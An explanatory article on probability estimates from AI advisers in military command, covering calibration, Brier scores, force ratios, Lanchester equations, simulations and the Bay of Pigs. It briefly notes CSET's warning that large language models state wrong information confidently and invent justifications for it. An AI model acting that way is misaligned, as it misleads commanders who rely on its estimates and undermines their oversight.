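# Probability estimates from AI advisers in military command decisions

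## Win probabilities and how their calibration is measured

An AI adviser is software that assesses a military situation or recommends action to a commander, who makes the final decision. Armed forces usually call it an AI decision-support system. It may also estimate an operation's chance of success, such as 80 percent for a river crossing and 55 percent for an air assault on the same town. These estimates help only if operations rated at 80 percent succeed about 80 percent of the time and the commander uses the ratings sensibly.

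Win probabilities enter a long-established planning routine. No commander can absorb everything that bears on a plan, so armies divide the work among a staff. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes how each section of the staff holds part of the information and turns it into judgments for the commander. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) sets out the planning sequence as South Korean planners know it. The staff analyses the mission, develops several candidate plans, called courses of action, tests each in a wargame against the enemy's most likely course, and recommends one. The paper proposes that AI run the wargame and compare the plans by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The system is a design, so nobody can yet say how good its probabilities would be.

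Armed forces already use related software. In June 2026 the United States launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options within seconds. Commanders make every decision, according to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The announcement does not mention odds. NATO declared its command system, Maven, fully operational in August 2026, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

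### What the percentage refers to

Many percentages in this field do not measure the chance of winning. In 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH 3, an experiment in Las Vegas in which software and human operators built courses of action for a simulated battle. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software took under a minute and showed "97% viability and tactical validity". People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options passed. Richards and Arrington explain that the standard was whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan can meet those constraints and still lose to a stronger enemy. Richards and Arrington add that the 97 percent came from a single vendor, which had cleaned and translated the data beforehand.

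After the previous round, Colonel John Ohlund said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that machines should next help show the risks, gains and losses of each course of action. Ohlund later described the DASH 3 software as taking risk into account, but the published figure is still a feasibility rate.

Other systems rank plans without giving odds of success. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes a method that searches for good starting positions for a mechanized battalion. Sixteen platoons and 14 possible locations allow about two quintillion arrangements. The method simulates a few thousand of them and keeps those in which the battalion loses little "combat value" and the enemy loses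 much. A full-strength armoured battalion has a combat value of 1.0, and the losses come from tables in US Army teaching material. The top-ranked arrangement beats the others in the simulation, but its score does not measure how often it would work on the ground. Similarly, the confidence scores that many AI models attach to their outputs can be read as probabilities only if testing shows that they match how often the outputs are correct.

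A number called "the chance of success" may have no clear meaning. SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), a business textbook, offers a check called the clairvoyance test. An event is clearly defined if someone who could see the future perfectly, but had no expertise, could say at once whether it happens, without first asking a question.

A prediction of military success can easily fail this test. Park and colleagues give a sample mission in which a battalion seizes an objective at 0600 on a stated date to prevent an enemy advance. A clairvoyant would need to know whether a seizure at 0700 counts, how long the battalion must hold the ground, and whether the mission succeeds if the battalion takes the objective but the enemy advances by another road. Their second example lists securing an objective, opening the way for follow-on forces and neutralizing the enemy in the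 area, and one plan may have a quite different chance of achieving each. A win probability is therefore the stated chance that a defined operation reaches a defined objective by a defined time. Without those details, nobody can check the number afterwards. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, similarly requires analysts to address the "likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome".

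### Calibration, resolution and the base rate

SmartOrg treats a probability as a statement of what somebody knows. In its example, a company president gives an oil prospect a 20 percent chance, a geologist with fresh survey data gives it 60 percent, and a worker who has just watched the well strike oil gives it 100 percent. All three can be right, given what each knows. So an operation has no single correct probability for an adviser to find, but people can measure an adviser's record over many operations.

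*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment on how people learn to judge probabilities, gives the standard definition of calibration. A judge is perfectly calibrated if, across all the cases they give the same probability, the outcome occurs in that share of cases. The usual failure is overconfidence, stating probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than one's accuracy warrants. An overconfident adviser overstates the chances of plans it expects to succeed and understates the chances of plans it doubts. Friedman (2025) notes in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that many political psychologists think national security officials are overconfident too. Leaders who exaggerate their chances should be more prone to start disastrous wars. Other scholars suspect that officials are underconfident.

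An adviser can be well calibrated just by always forecasting the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable cases. If half of comparable attacks succeed, an adviser that rates every attack at 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but gives a commander no help in choosing among them. This adviser lacks resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate cases that turn out differently.

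Weather forecasters developed most of this vocabulary, and they call calibration "reliability". Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking forecasts, describe reliability and resolution as independent attributes. Resolution here is an adviser's ability to tell good plans from bad ones, and statistical adjustment cannot improve it. A staff can correct poor reliability through recalibration, which means adjusting stated probabilities to fit the adviser's past record. For example, if plans the adviser rated at 90 percent have succeeded 60 percent of the time, the staff can replace each new 90 with 60.

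### The Brier score and a worked example

The common measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all cases:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, *y* the outcome and *N* the number of cases. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain scores 0 if always right and 1 if always wrong, while one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

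Suppose an exercise runs 100 operations, whatever the adviser thinks of them. The adviser rates 50 at 90 percent and 50 at 30 percent.

| Adviser's rating | Operations | Successes | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 50 | 30 | 60 percent | 16.5 |
| 30 percent | 50 | 20 | 40 percent | 12.5 |

In the first row, each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the 20 failures account for 16.2 of the row's 16.5. The total across all rows is 29, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.29. Estimating 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, so by this measure the adviser's estimates are worse than having none.

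Yet its ratings carry information, since the operations it preferred did succeed more often. In 1973 Allan Murphy found a way to separate the two facts. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, slightly simplified, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

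*ō* is the base rate, *P* is a rating the adviser uses, *n* is the number of operations given that rating, and *f* is the share of those operations that succeed.

- Uncertainty: half of the operations succeed, so this part is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Calibration error: the ratings miss by 30 points in one half of the cases and by 10 in the other, which gives 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05.
- Resolution: each group lies 10 points from the base rate, which gives 0.01.

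The sum is 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.29. The adviser's overconfidence adds 0.05, five times the 0.01 that its little skill subtracts.

Siegert shows that the same parts can be found by comparing scores. Replacing the adviser's 90 and 30 percent with the observed 60 and 40 percent lowers the score from 0.29 to 0.24. This drop of 0.05 is the calibration error, and the remaining 0.01 between 0.24 and the constant forecast's 0.25 is the resolution. The 0.24 is slightly too favorable to the adviser because the correction comes from the same cases used to grade it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the general point that a split calculated from a sample overstates what recalibration could achieve.

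The uncertainty part of the Brier score doesn't depend on the adviser's quality, so comparing raw scores can be misleading. Where 95 percent of operations succeed, an adviser that always estimates 95 percent scores 0.0475 without using any information about individual operations. A vendor that tests its product on easy missions will therefore report a good Brier score. A fair test compares the adviser with a simple forecast for the same operations. Siegert warns that the overall base rate is often too weak a benchmark when the cases show an obvious pattern that a better simple forecast could use.

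### From a probability to a decision

To decide whether to attack, a commander must consider both the probability of success and the stakes. Suppose success is worth 100 and failure −200, relative to staying put. An attack with probability *p* of success is then worth 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds two thirds. This is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is worth more than not acting.

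When the adviser from the exercise says 90 percent, an attack appears to be worth 90 − 20 = 70, so the commander attacks. But such attacks succeed only 60 percent of the time, so each is actually worth 60 − 80 = −20, and fifty of them lose 1,000 in total. A calibrated estimate of 60 percent is below the threshold, so the commander would have launched none of them. The adviser also says 30 percent when the true frequency is 40 percent, but this does no harm here because the commander would hold back at either number. Miscalibration changes a decision only when the threshold falls between the stated probability and the true frequency.

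If the loss from failure is lowered to 100, the threshold falls to one half. The same overconfident adviser now leads the commander to the right decision every time, because the operations it rates at 90 percent are worth 20 each on average and the ones it rates at 30 percent are worth avoiding. The forecaster who always says 50 percent has a better Brier score but offers no guidance. A Brier score is therefore a poor substitute for considering which decisions an adviser will inform.

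Resolution has the same limit. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* points out that two sets of judgments with equal resolution can favour opposite decisions at different thresholds. Suppose two calibrated advisers assess the same 100 operations, half of which succeed. The first rates 50 at 60 percent and 50 at 40 percent. The second rates ten at 80 percent and the other 90 at about 47 percent. Both have a resolution of 0.01. Suppose also that a successful attack gains 100. If a failed attack loses 200, the first adviser's estimates justify no attacks, while the second's justify ten, with an expected gain of 40 each. If a failed attack loses 100, the first adviser's estimates justify 50 attacks with a total expected gain of 1,000, while the second's justify ten with a total of 600.

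This arithmetic requires someone to state the stakes. According to an article published by the CIA, decision analysis in the Stanford tradition required decision makers to state their values explicitly. Commanders may dislike putting a value on a failed attack, but a rule such as "attack above 70 percent" already implies one. The matter becomes pressing with the systems described in *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026), which act on their own once their confidence reaches a set level. White wants military leaders to set those levels before the fighting starts. This is sound advice, but a 90 percent level means little unless someone has tested how often the system is right when it reports 90 percent confidence.

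### Probability and analytic confidence

One estimate of 60 percent may draw on weeks of reconnaissance and another on a single intercepted message. Analytic confidence is how well grounded an estimate is, as distinct from how likely the event is. In a directive, ODNI tells analysts to explain both, but never to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The directive did not define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies came to use the term inconsistently.

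This confusion also arose in 2011, when American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) that the officials' estimates ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. President Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty"; Kay quotes the remark in *The Point of Probabilities*. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that a range of probabilities can always be logically condensed into a single figure, and that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how much new information might change that figure. Their later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the responsiveness of the estimate to new information.

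A commander can calculate the value of an estimate's responsiveness to new evidence. If a win is worth 100 points and a loss −200, attacking is worthwhile only when the probability of winning exceeds two thirds, so at an estimate of 60 percent the commander would not attack. A drone flight that is equally likely to move the estimate to 85 or 35 percent would, half the time, reveal an attack worth 85 − 30 = 55 points. The flight is therefore worth 27.5 points on average, minus any harm from the delay. If the 60 percent is so well supported that no flight could move it, waiting gains nothing. The 60 percent figure alone doesn't show which situation the commander is in.

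### What a single outcome can show

When a plan rated at 70 percent fails, the failure is only weak evidence that the rating was wrong, because about three in ten such plans should fail even if the ratings are accurate. A single result can disprove a rating only if the rating was 0 or 100 percent. If the true chance had been 40 percent, failure would have been twice as likely as under the stated 70, so the failure doubles the odds in favour of 40. A commander who began with odds of nine to one in favour of the adviser's figure should now put them at nine to two, which still gives that figure a better than 80 percent chance of being right.

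One successful operation is as weak a test of a probability estimate as one failed operation. Before the raid on bin Laden's compound, some officials put the chance that he was there at 95 percent, and another put it at 40 percent. He was there, but events with a 40 percent chance happen two times in five, so the lower estimate may have been a fair reading of the evidence its author had. Decision analysts therefore distinguish good decisions from good outcomes.

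A long record can reveal poor calibration. In the exercise, 20 of the 50 operations rated 90 percent likely to succeed failed, when about five failures would be expected from a calibrated adviser. If the operations were independent, a calibrated adviser would do that badly by chance less than once in a million tries. Testing an adviser therefore requires many comparable cases, and wars provide few. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that scarce combat data limits what an AI system can predict about combat, and that some questions, such as what the enemy will do, will remain partly uncertain however good the system becomes.

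### Relying too much and too little

Commanders who rarely see a long record of an adviser's estimates must decide by other means how far to trust it, and they can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. A commander may follow wrong advice, like the one in the example who attacks on every 90 percent rating, or miss what the machine does not flag, such as an exposed flank. CSET adds that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can make matters worse by presenting wrong information confidently and inventing justifications for it. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High-Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) writes that stress and organisational pressure also strain judgment when time is short.

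Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. A commander makes this mistake by dropping a well-calibrated adviser after the failure of one plan it rated 70 percent likely to succeed, unless there were other reasons to doubt the adviser.

Trust earned on one task can also carry over to another. Henley quotes an Air Force lieutenant, Ashley Nguyen, who arrived at DASH 3 sceptical but came to trust the software more because some of its plans were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. Such plans are a good reason to let software write a first draft, but they give a commander no reason to believe it when it puts the chance of victory at 80 percent.

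## Force ratios, combat equations and simulations as sources of odds

Military staffs estimated the odds of winning battles long before they had AI. They compared the sizes of the two forces, scored the weapons on each side, solved equations for the losses, and later simulated the battle many times on a computer. An AI adviser may well get its win probability from the same methods. In the South Korean design, for example, the probability would come from a simulated wargame. How far a commander should trust it therefore depends partly on how well these methods have predicted real battles.

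### Planning ratios and the correlation of forces

The simplest method divides one side's strength by the other's. Under the best-known rule, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. US Army planners use a longer list of ratios, which The Dupuy Institute's *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019) reproduces from a draft manual. The listed minimums are 3 to 1 for a deliberate attack, 2.5 to 1 for a hasty one, 1 to 1 for a counterattack and 18 to 1 for the lead element of a penetration. A unit in a deliberate defence may face three times its own strength, and a unit fighting a delaying action six times.

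The Army has also attached a probability to the rule. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, traces it to a 1991 staff college text that gave a defender "approximately a 50-50 probability" of beating an attacker about three times as strong. The text used the ratio only to decide where units should start, since a commander could later reinforce them, support them from the air or pull them back. By 2014 the Army had dropped this caveat. Its manual FM 6-0, quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019), gave defenders "over a 50 percent probability" at the same ratio and described this as historical. Army guidance also warns planners not to recommend plans "based solely on mathematical analysis of force ratios", though the Dupuy Institute notes that it then refers them to the table of ratios.

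Soviet staffs made a fuller calculation, called the correlation of forces and means. They scored each type of weapon or unit against a standard one, added up each side's scores, and compared the totals for the whole front and for the sector where they planned to break through. They then worked out how many troops to move from quiet sectors to get the ratio they wanted in the breakthrough sector. American staffs now use the term too. Military History Online's *Mastering the Correlation of Forces* lists unit strength, weapons capability, force ratios and expected losses among the factors they weigh. These scores let a staff count tanks and riflemen in one total, but to turn a ratio of 3 to 1 into a probability, someone has to count how often attackers at that ratio have won.

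### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how two forces wear each other down. Suppose the sides have *A* and *B* fighters and everyone can aim at any enemy. Each fighter on side A puts *a* enemies out of action per unit of time, and each fighter on side B puts out *b*. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, solves for the winner without working out how long the battle lasts. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves *aA dA = bB dB*. Integrating both sides gives

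$$aA^2 - bB^2 = \text{constant}$$

This quantity never changes, so its sign at the start determines who wins. The model is called the "square law" because a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

If 1,000 fighters face 800 equally effective ones, the effectiveness terms cancel and *A*² − *B*² stays at 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000 throughout the battle. When the smaller side reaches zero, *A*² is 360,000, so the larger side has lost 400 fighters and has 600 left.

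The result depends on everybody fighting at once. MacKay shows how a weaker side can win by fighting its enemy one part at a time. In this example, if the 800 fight the 1,000 as two successive groups of 500, they have about 625 fighters left after defeating the first group and about 374 after the second.

Lanchester had a different law for unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling an area. Under this law, a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's, because a crowded area offers more targets. Strength grows in proportion to numbers rather than to their square, so a force of 1,000 that destroys a force of 800 has only 200 left.

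### How the assumed uncertainty sets the odds

These equations predict a winner without giving a probability. To get odds from them, someone has to treat an input as uncertain. Relative effectiveness is the natural choice, since no staff knows it exactly before the fighting.

Under the square law the 800 win if *b* × 800² exceeds *a* × 1,000², which means they must be more than 1.56 times as effective as their opponents. Suppose the effectiveness ratio has a lognormal distribution centred on equality. Its logarithm then follows a bell curve around zero, so the smaller side is as likely to be twice as good as half as good. The larger side's chance is

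$$P(\text{larger side wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln 1.5625}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Log standard deviation | Effectiveness ratio in about two thirds of cases | Larger side wins, square law | Larger side wins, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 to 1.28 | 96 percent | 81 percent |
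| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 81 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 67 percent | 59 percent |

The forces are the same in every row. Two staffs could agree on the numbers, the equation and the best guess about troop quality, and still report 96 and 67 percent because one is surer of that guess. Switching from the square law to the linear law lowers the odds exactly as much as doubling the spread does.

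Historical evidence can help in choosing a realistic spread. The Dupuy Institute judges from the fighting around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943 that German divisions were two or three times better than their Soviet opponents. If that figure translates roughly into Lanchester's terms, a spread of 0.25 is hard to defend for an enemy whose quality is unknown, because it would give the smaller side only a one-in-360 chance of having a twofold advantage. A spread of 0.5 raises that chance to about one in 12.

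The odds also depend on when each side gives up, since few armies fight to the last soldier. Suppose the 1,000 break off after losing 30 percent and the 800 after losing half. The smaller side now needs to be only 1.06 times as effective to match the larger. With a spread of 0.5, the larger side's chance of winning under the square law falls from 81 to 55 percent. Staffs have little evidence for setting these limits. GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980), a report by the US Congress's auditors, quotes a researcher who called fixed casualty limits a "gross oversimplification not supported by combat data".

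Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, apply similar reasoning to the three-to-one rule and add random losses to the square law. Without the randomness, an attack at 3 to 1 is an even fight only if each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker, because three squared is nine. If the attackers give up at 30 percent losses and the defenders at 50, the defenders need to be only 6.12 times as effective. With randomness added, the defenders who tolerate heavier losses keep the advantage even when their effectiveness is somewhat below that level. An attack at 3 to 1 can therefore have good or bad odds, depending on values that the rule leaves out. Liang and Zhong do not test their probabilities on real battles.

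### The three-to-one rule against the record

The Dupuy Institute's *Three-to-One Rule versus the 752 Case Division-level Data Base* (2019) compares the Army's figure with data on engagements from 1904 to 1991. It keeps 570 cases after excluding 102 limited attacks, such as probes by a small part of the force.

| Attacker's strength per 1 of the defender's | Engagements | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
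| 0.20 | 2 | 0 percent |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 8 | 25 percent |
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 62 | 52 percent |
| 1.00 to 1.49 | 133 | 62 percent |
| 1.50 to 1.99 | 108 | 66 percent |
| 2.00 to 2.49 | 49 | 80 percent |
| 2.50 to 2.99 | 48 | 83 percent |
| 3.00 to 3.49 | 40 | 70 percent |
| 3.50 to 3.98 | 29 | 76 percent |
| 4.06 to 5.87 | 55 | 73 percent |
| 6.06 to 7.90 | 17 | 88 percent |
| 8.20 to 17.87 | 17 | 100 percent |
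| 56.20 to 109.98 | 2 | 100 percent |

At force ratios just over three to one, attackers won 70 percent of the time, whereas the Army manual implies less than 50 percent. The manual presented its figure as historical, but this record contradicts it. The drop from 83 to 70 percent between neighbouring rows could easily be chance, because each row covers only 40 or 50 battles.

By a rough measure based on the table, knowing the force ratio improves a commander's forecast only a little. Attackers won 69 percent of these battles overall, and a forecaster who gave 69 percent every time would have a Brier score of about 0.215. Giving each battle the win rate of its own row improves the score to about 0.199. The resolution is therefore about 0.016, and even that is an overestimate, because the forecasts are graded on the same battles they were drawn from.

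The pattern is weaker in earlier wars. In The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019), outnumbered attackers won 54 percent of the time, and attackers with slightly more than double the defender's strength won 50 percent. Troop quality explains some of the variation that force ratios don't. Around Kharkov and Kursk, German attackers with at least 1.91 times the defender's strength won all 21 engagements, while Soviet attackers at ratios between 1.91 and 2.89 won only five of nine.

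Christopher Lawrence, the historian who ran these tests, points out that some outnumbered commanders attacked because they had advantages in morale, training or position that outweighed the numbers. The outnumbered attacks in the table are therefore mostly ones that commanders thought worth trying. A commander who reads 52 percent from the table and orders an attack that others would have refused should expect worse odds. The same bias would affect an AI adviser that learned from such a record.

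Scholars had already argued over the rule in the 1980s, when NATO's prospects against the Warsaw Pact seemed to depend on it. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), the political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on the rule, and the analyst Joshua Epstein attacked it using research by Trevor Dupuy, an American officer and military historian. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, Dupuy defended them in 1989, and the editors of *International Security* then ended the exchange. The main dispute was whether a count of forces can represent military power at all.

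Epstein's alternative followed the battle over time and accounted for each side's willingness to accept losses and give up ground. However, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) quotes a 1988 congressional publication which warned that the model "cannot be used to predict the outcome of a real conflict". The publication gave the same warning about every quantitative method of comparing two forces, because leadership, morale and tactical skill are hard to measure.

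### Explaining battles after the event

Dupuy's Quantified Judgment Model starts with a score for a force's weapons and adjusts it for circumstances such as terrain, posture and surprise. It then multiplies the result by a combat effectiveness value, which is meant to capture leadership, training, morale and other human qualities. The side with the higher final score should win.

The difficulty is that the effectiveness value can come from the outcome of the battle itself. In an article on testing a later version of the model, the Dupuy Institute describes running each historical battle with both sides set to equal effectiveness. The testers used the result to work out what the value should have been, then ran the battle again with that value. Only the first run resembles a forecast, because the second uses information from the outcome. Dupuy also wrote, in a passage the Dupuy Institute reprints,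 that whenever an outnumbered force succeeded, "its combat power was greater than that of the loser". If an analyst infers combat power from the victory, no battle can disprove that claim.

The method can still make real predictions if the value comes from earlier battles between the same armies. An analyst who measured the German advantage in the spring of 1943 could have applied it in July, but there is no such record for a new enemy. Gallitelli adds that South African mathematicians found errors in Dupuy's formula for the value.

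Davis and Blumenthal (1991) reached a similar judgement in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They wrote that raw force ratios have historically borne no relation to outcomes, which is a stronger claim than the table above supports. They thought results make more sense once a model allows for terrain, preparation, organisation and training. But some of those values may be unknown before a battle, so the models are sometimes better at describing past battles than at predicting new ones.

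Lanchester's equations have the same problem. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that the square law closely matched American strength during the 36 days of fighting on Iwo Jima. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a later analysis in which the square law accounts for 99 percent of the variation in the data. But the linear law accounts for 90 percent and a logarithmic law for 94. The three laws would give different odds for the next battle, and a good fit to one battle does not show which to use. Engel cautioned against treating the result as a validation, according to GAO, which found it "widely contradicted by numerous other studies".

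Lanchester's basic laws fit the battle of Kursk poorly. Analysts then tried a general equation with adjustable powers instead of fixed ones, but the best powers varied so much from battle to battle that MacKay calls this type of model "of little use in advance prediction". MacKay finds the poor fits unsurprising because the square law describes a constant mêlée in which nobody could keep good records, while battles with good daily records tend to be strings of smaller engagements.

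### Simulations and the Gulf War

Computer simulations combine many such calculations with rules for how units move, find each other, shoot and retreat, and each rule needs data. GAO reviewed more than 900 technical reports and articles for its 1980 study and found the data weak. The speeds of advance that NATO countries used differed by factors of three to five and had lost almost any link to historical fact. A field experiment with antitank missiles showed that one detailed simulation made serious errors about which units could see each other. In another study, switching between equally likely terrain and scenarios could reverse the choice of weapon.

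The Pentagon replied that senior officials relied on studies rather than models, and that the director of each study judged how far to trust the model. GAO accepted the distinction but doubted that the director's judgment was a reliable safeguard. It cited a study of how many tanks to hold in reserve, in which a single analyst had controlled an undocumented model throughout.

A decade later Davis and Blumenthal, both experienced modellers, thought the Pentagon's approach "fatally flawed". They reported that military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. When policymakers asked in 1989 how small NATO's forces could safely become, estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the presenters did not at first discuss the uncertainty. In November 1990, as the United States considered a ground offensive against Iraqi forces in Kuwait,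 most analysts' models still dealt almost entirely with American forces defending.

Forecasters made predictions about the Gulf War anyway. The notes to an article by the Dupuy Institute list a December 1990 paper by Epstein on the price of victory and a *Chicago Tribune* piece by Mearsheimer, who expected a decisive American win. Published forecasts of American deaths ran into the thousands, but about 150 Americans died in combat. A column by Mike Royko titled "Most Experts Really Blew It This Time" ran in the *Tribune* on 28 February 1991, the day the fighting stopped.

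Forecasts that miss so widely in the same direction probably share a fault, most likely in how they treat troop quality. This is only one war, however, and Mearsheimer correctly predicted the winner. The Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019) describes the two armies' morale, motivation and performance as extremely disparate. In its list of Gulf War attacks, the only one that failed at about three to one was by the Iraqis, at Khafji.

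### Comparing plans instead of predicting battles

Defenders of combat models answer that nobody should use them to predict. Davis and Blumenthal want staffs to use them to explore a problem and organise what is known, rather than as "answer machines". A staff choosing between two river crossings may not need the true chance of success at either. If a model overstates the losses at both by a third, the staff can still use it to pick the better site. Even a crude model can improve a plan. MacKay notes that teachers of tactics value Lanchester's equations because they prompt thought about the conditions of a fight, such as whether to divide a force.

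This defence works only if the model's errors affect all the plans about equally, and often they do not. Davis and Blumenthal describe large wargames that gave too little credit for surprise, fast manoeuvre and flank attacks. Officers who played them wrongly learned that offensives fail without a big advantage in numbers. A model with this fault will overrate a frontal assault relative to a flanking move. Similarly, methods that add up weapon scores always rate light infantry poorly, even though more detailed analysis can show that it is very cost-effective for some missions.

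A comparison also needs the right measure. GAO retells a British case from the Second World War in which anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships seemed wasteful because they shot down only about 4 percent of attacking aircraft. But the guns were there to protect the ships, and they did. Among ships that were attacked, 10 percent of those with guns sank, compared with 25 percent of those without.

Even a correct ranking does not tell the commander whether the best plan clears the decision threshold. That takes a calibrated probability.

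### What a share of simulated runs measures

Many simulations include chance, so a staff can run the same plan repeatedly and count the successes. If the plan succeeds in 810 of 1,000 runs, the screen may show "81 percent". That figure is the plan's success rate in the simulation, which may differ from its chance of success in combat.

A simulation of the battle of 1,000 against 800 might treat the fighters as equal and leave to chance only which shots hit. Good and bad luck then average out over so many fighters, and the larger side wins practically every run. If the program also draws the effectiveness ratio at random before each run, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, the larger side wins about 81 percent of the runs. With a log standard deviation of 1, it wins 67 percent. The programmer can therefore change the odds from near certainty to two in three without learning anything new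 about either force.

Running the simulation more times makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Ten thousand runs would fix the 81 percent figure to within about one percentage point. But if the smaller side's troops are typically 1.5 times as effective, the larger side's chance is about 53 percent, and more runs with the old setting would not reveal the mistake. Nor would they reveal the effect of enemy actions the programmer never considered. Games with human players can include some of those actions, but they produce far fewer runs to count.

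A staff has to recalibrate the share of simulated battles won against events outside the simulation before using it as the chance of winning in the field. Because there were so few wars to draw on, GAO looked to historical research and realistic mock battles. It had high hopes for the Army's planned National Training Center, where instruments would record the movements, shots and hits of whole battalions against a trained opponent. Such records can correct a simulation's assumptions about movement and fire, but they are less useful for learning how soldiers behave in real combat.

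## Historical cases of leaders given odds

Leaders got odds from staffs and intelligence agencies long before computers could supply them. Where documents or first-hand accounts survive, a reader can compare what the experts estimated, how much of it reached the leader, and what the leader did with it.

### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

In January 1961 the new US president, John F. Kennedy, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, to review a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles near the city of Trinidad, where they would hold a beachhead and set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. The Chiefs replied on 3 February that the plan, despite its shortcomings, had "a fair chance of ultimate success", according to the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*.

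The Chiefs expected the landing to work, but they thought ultimate success would require a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They listed both the degree of popular support and the Cuban army's ability to counterattack as unknown. They used "fair chance" in their conclusions to describe ultimate success, apparently meaning Castro's overthrow, but in the supporting study to describe holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and inspire uprisings.

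A committee under Brigadier General David Gray had studied the plan for the Chiefs. In the Harvard teaching case *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, Bates and Rosenbloom (1998) report that the committee was somewhat pessimistic and that the Chiefs muted its doubts. Gray later said the committee had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good", but members of the new administration read it as an endorsement. Gray gave this explanation after the invasion had failed, when he had reason to stress his doubts. Later histories attribute to him a figure of about 30 percent, but a figure written down in February 1961 would be better evidence.

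Kennedy's other advisers were more optimistic, though often about easier goals. According to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, the CIA called the likelihood of success "very high" in a briefing on 30 January, but only for holding the first area long enough to bring in a provisional government. On 8 February the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told Kennedy that the Defense Department and the CIA were "quite enthusiastic". Richard Bissell, who ran the project at the CIA, wrote of "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least causing a damaging civil war.

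Three officers did give a numerical estimate for one part of the plan. After inspecting the exiles' training camp in late February, they put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, according to Bates and Rosenbloom. They also reported that the invasion would fail without surprise. Together, these judgments imply that the chance of success was at most about 15 percent. Yet the Chiefs then told Kennedy that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

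The plan also changed in March, when the CIA moved the landing from Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles to the west, because Kennedy found the Trinidad landing too conspicuous. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* records that the Chiefs called the new site feasible but preferred Trinidad, and warned that popular support might be limited because the new site was hard to reach. The February estimate therefore applied to a different operation from the one Kennedy approved.

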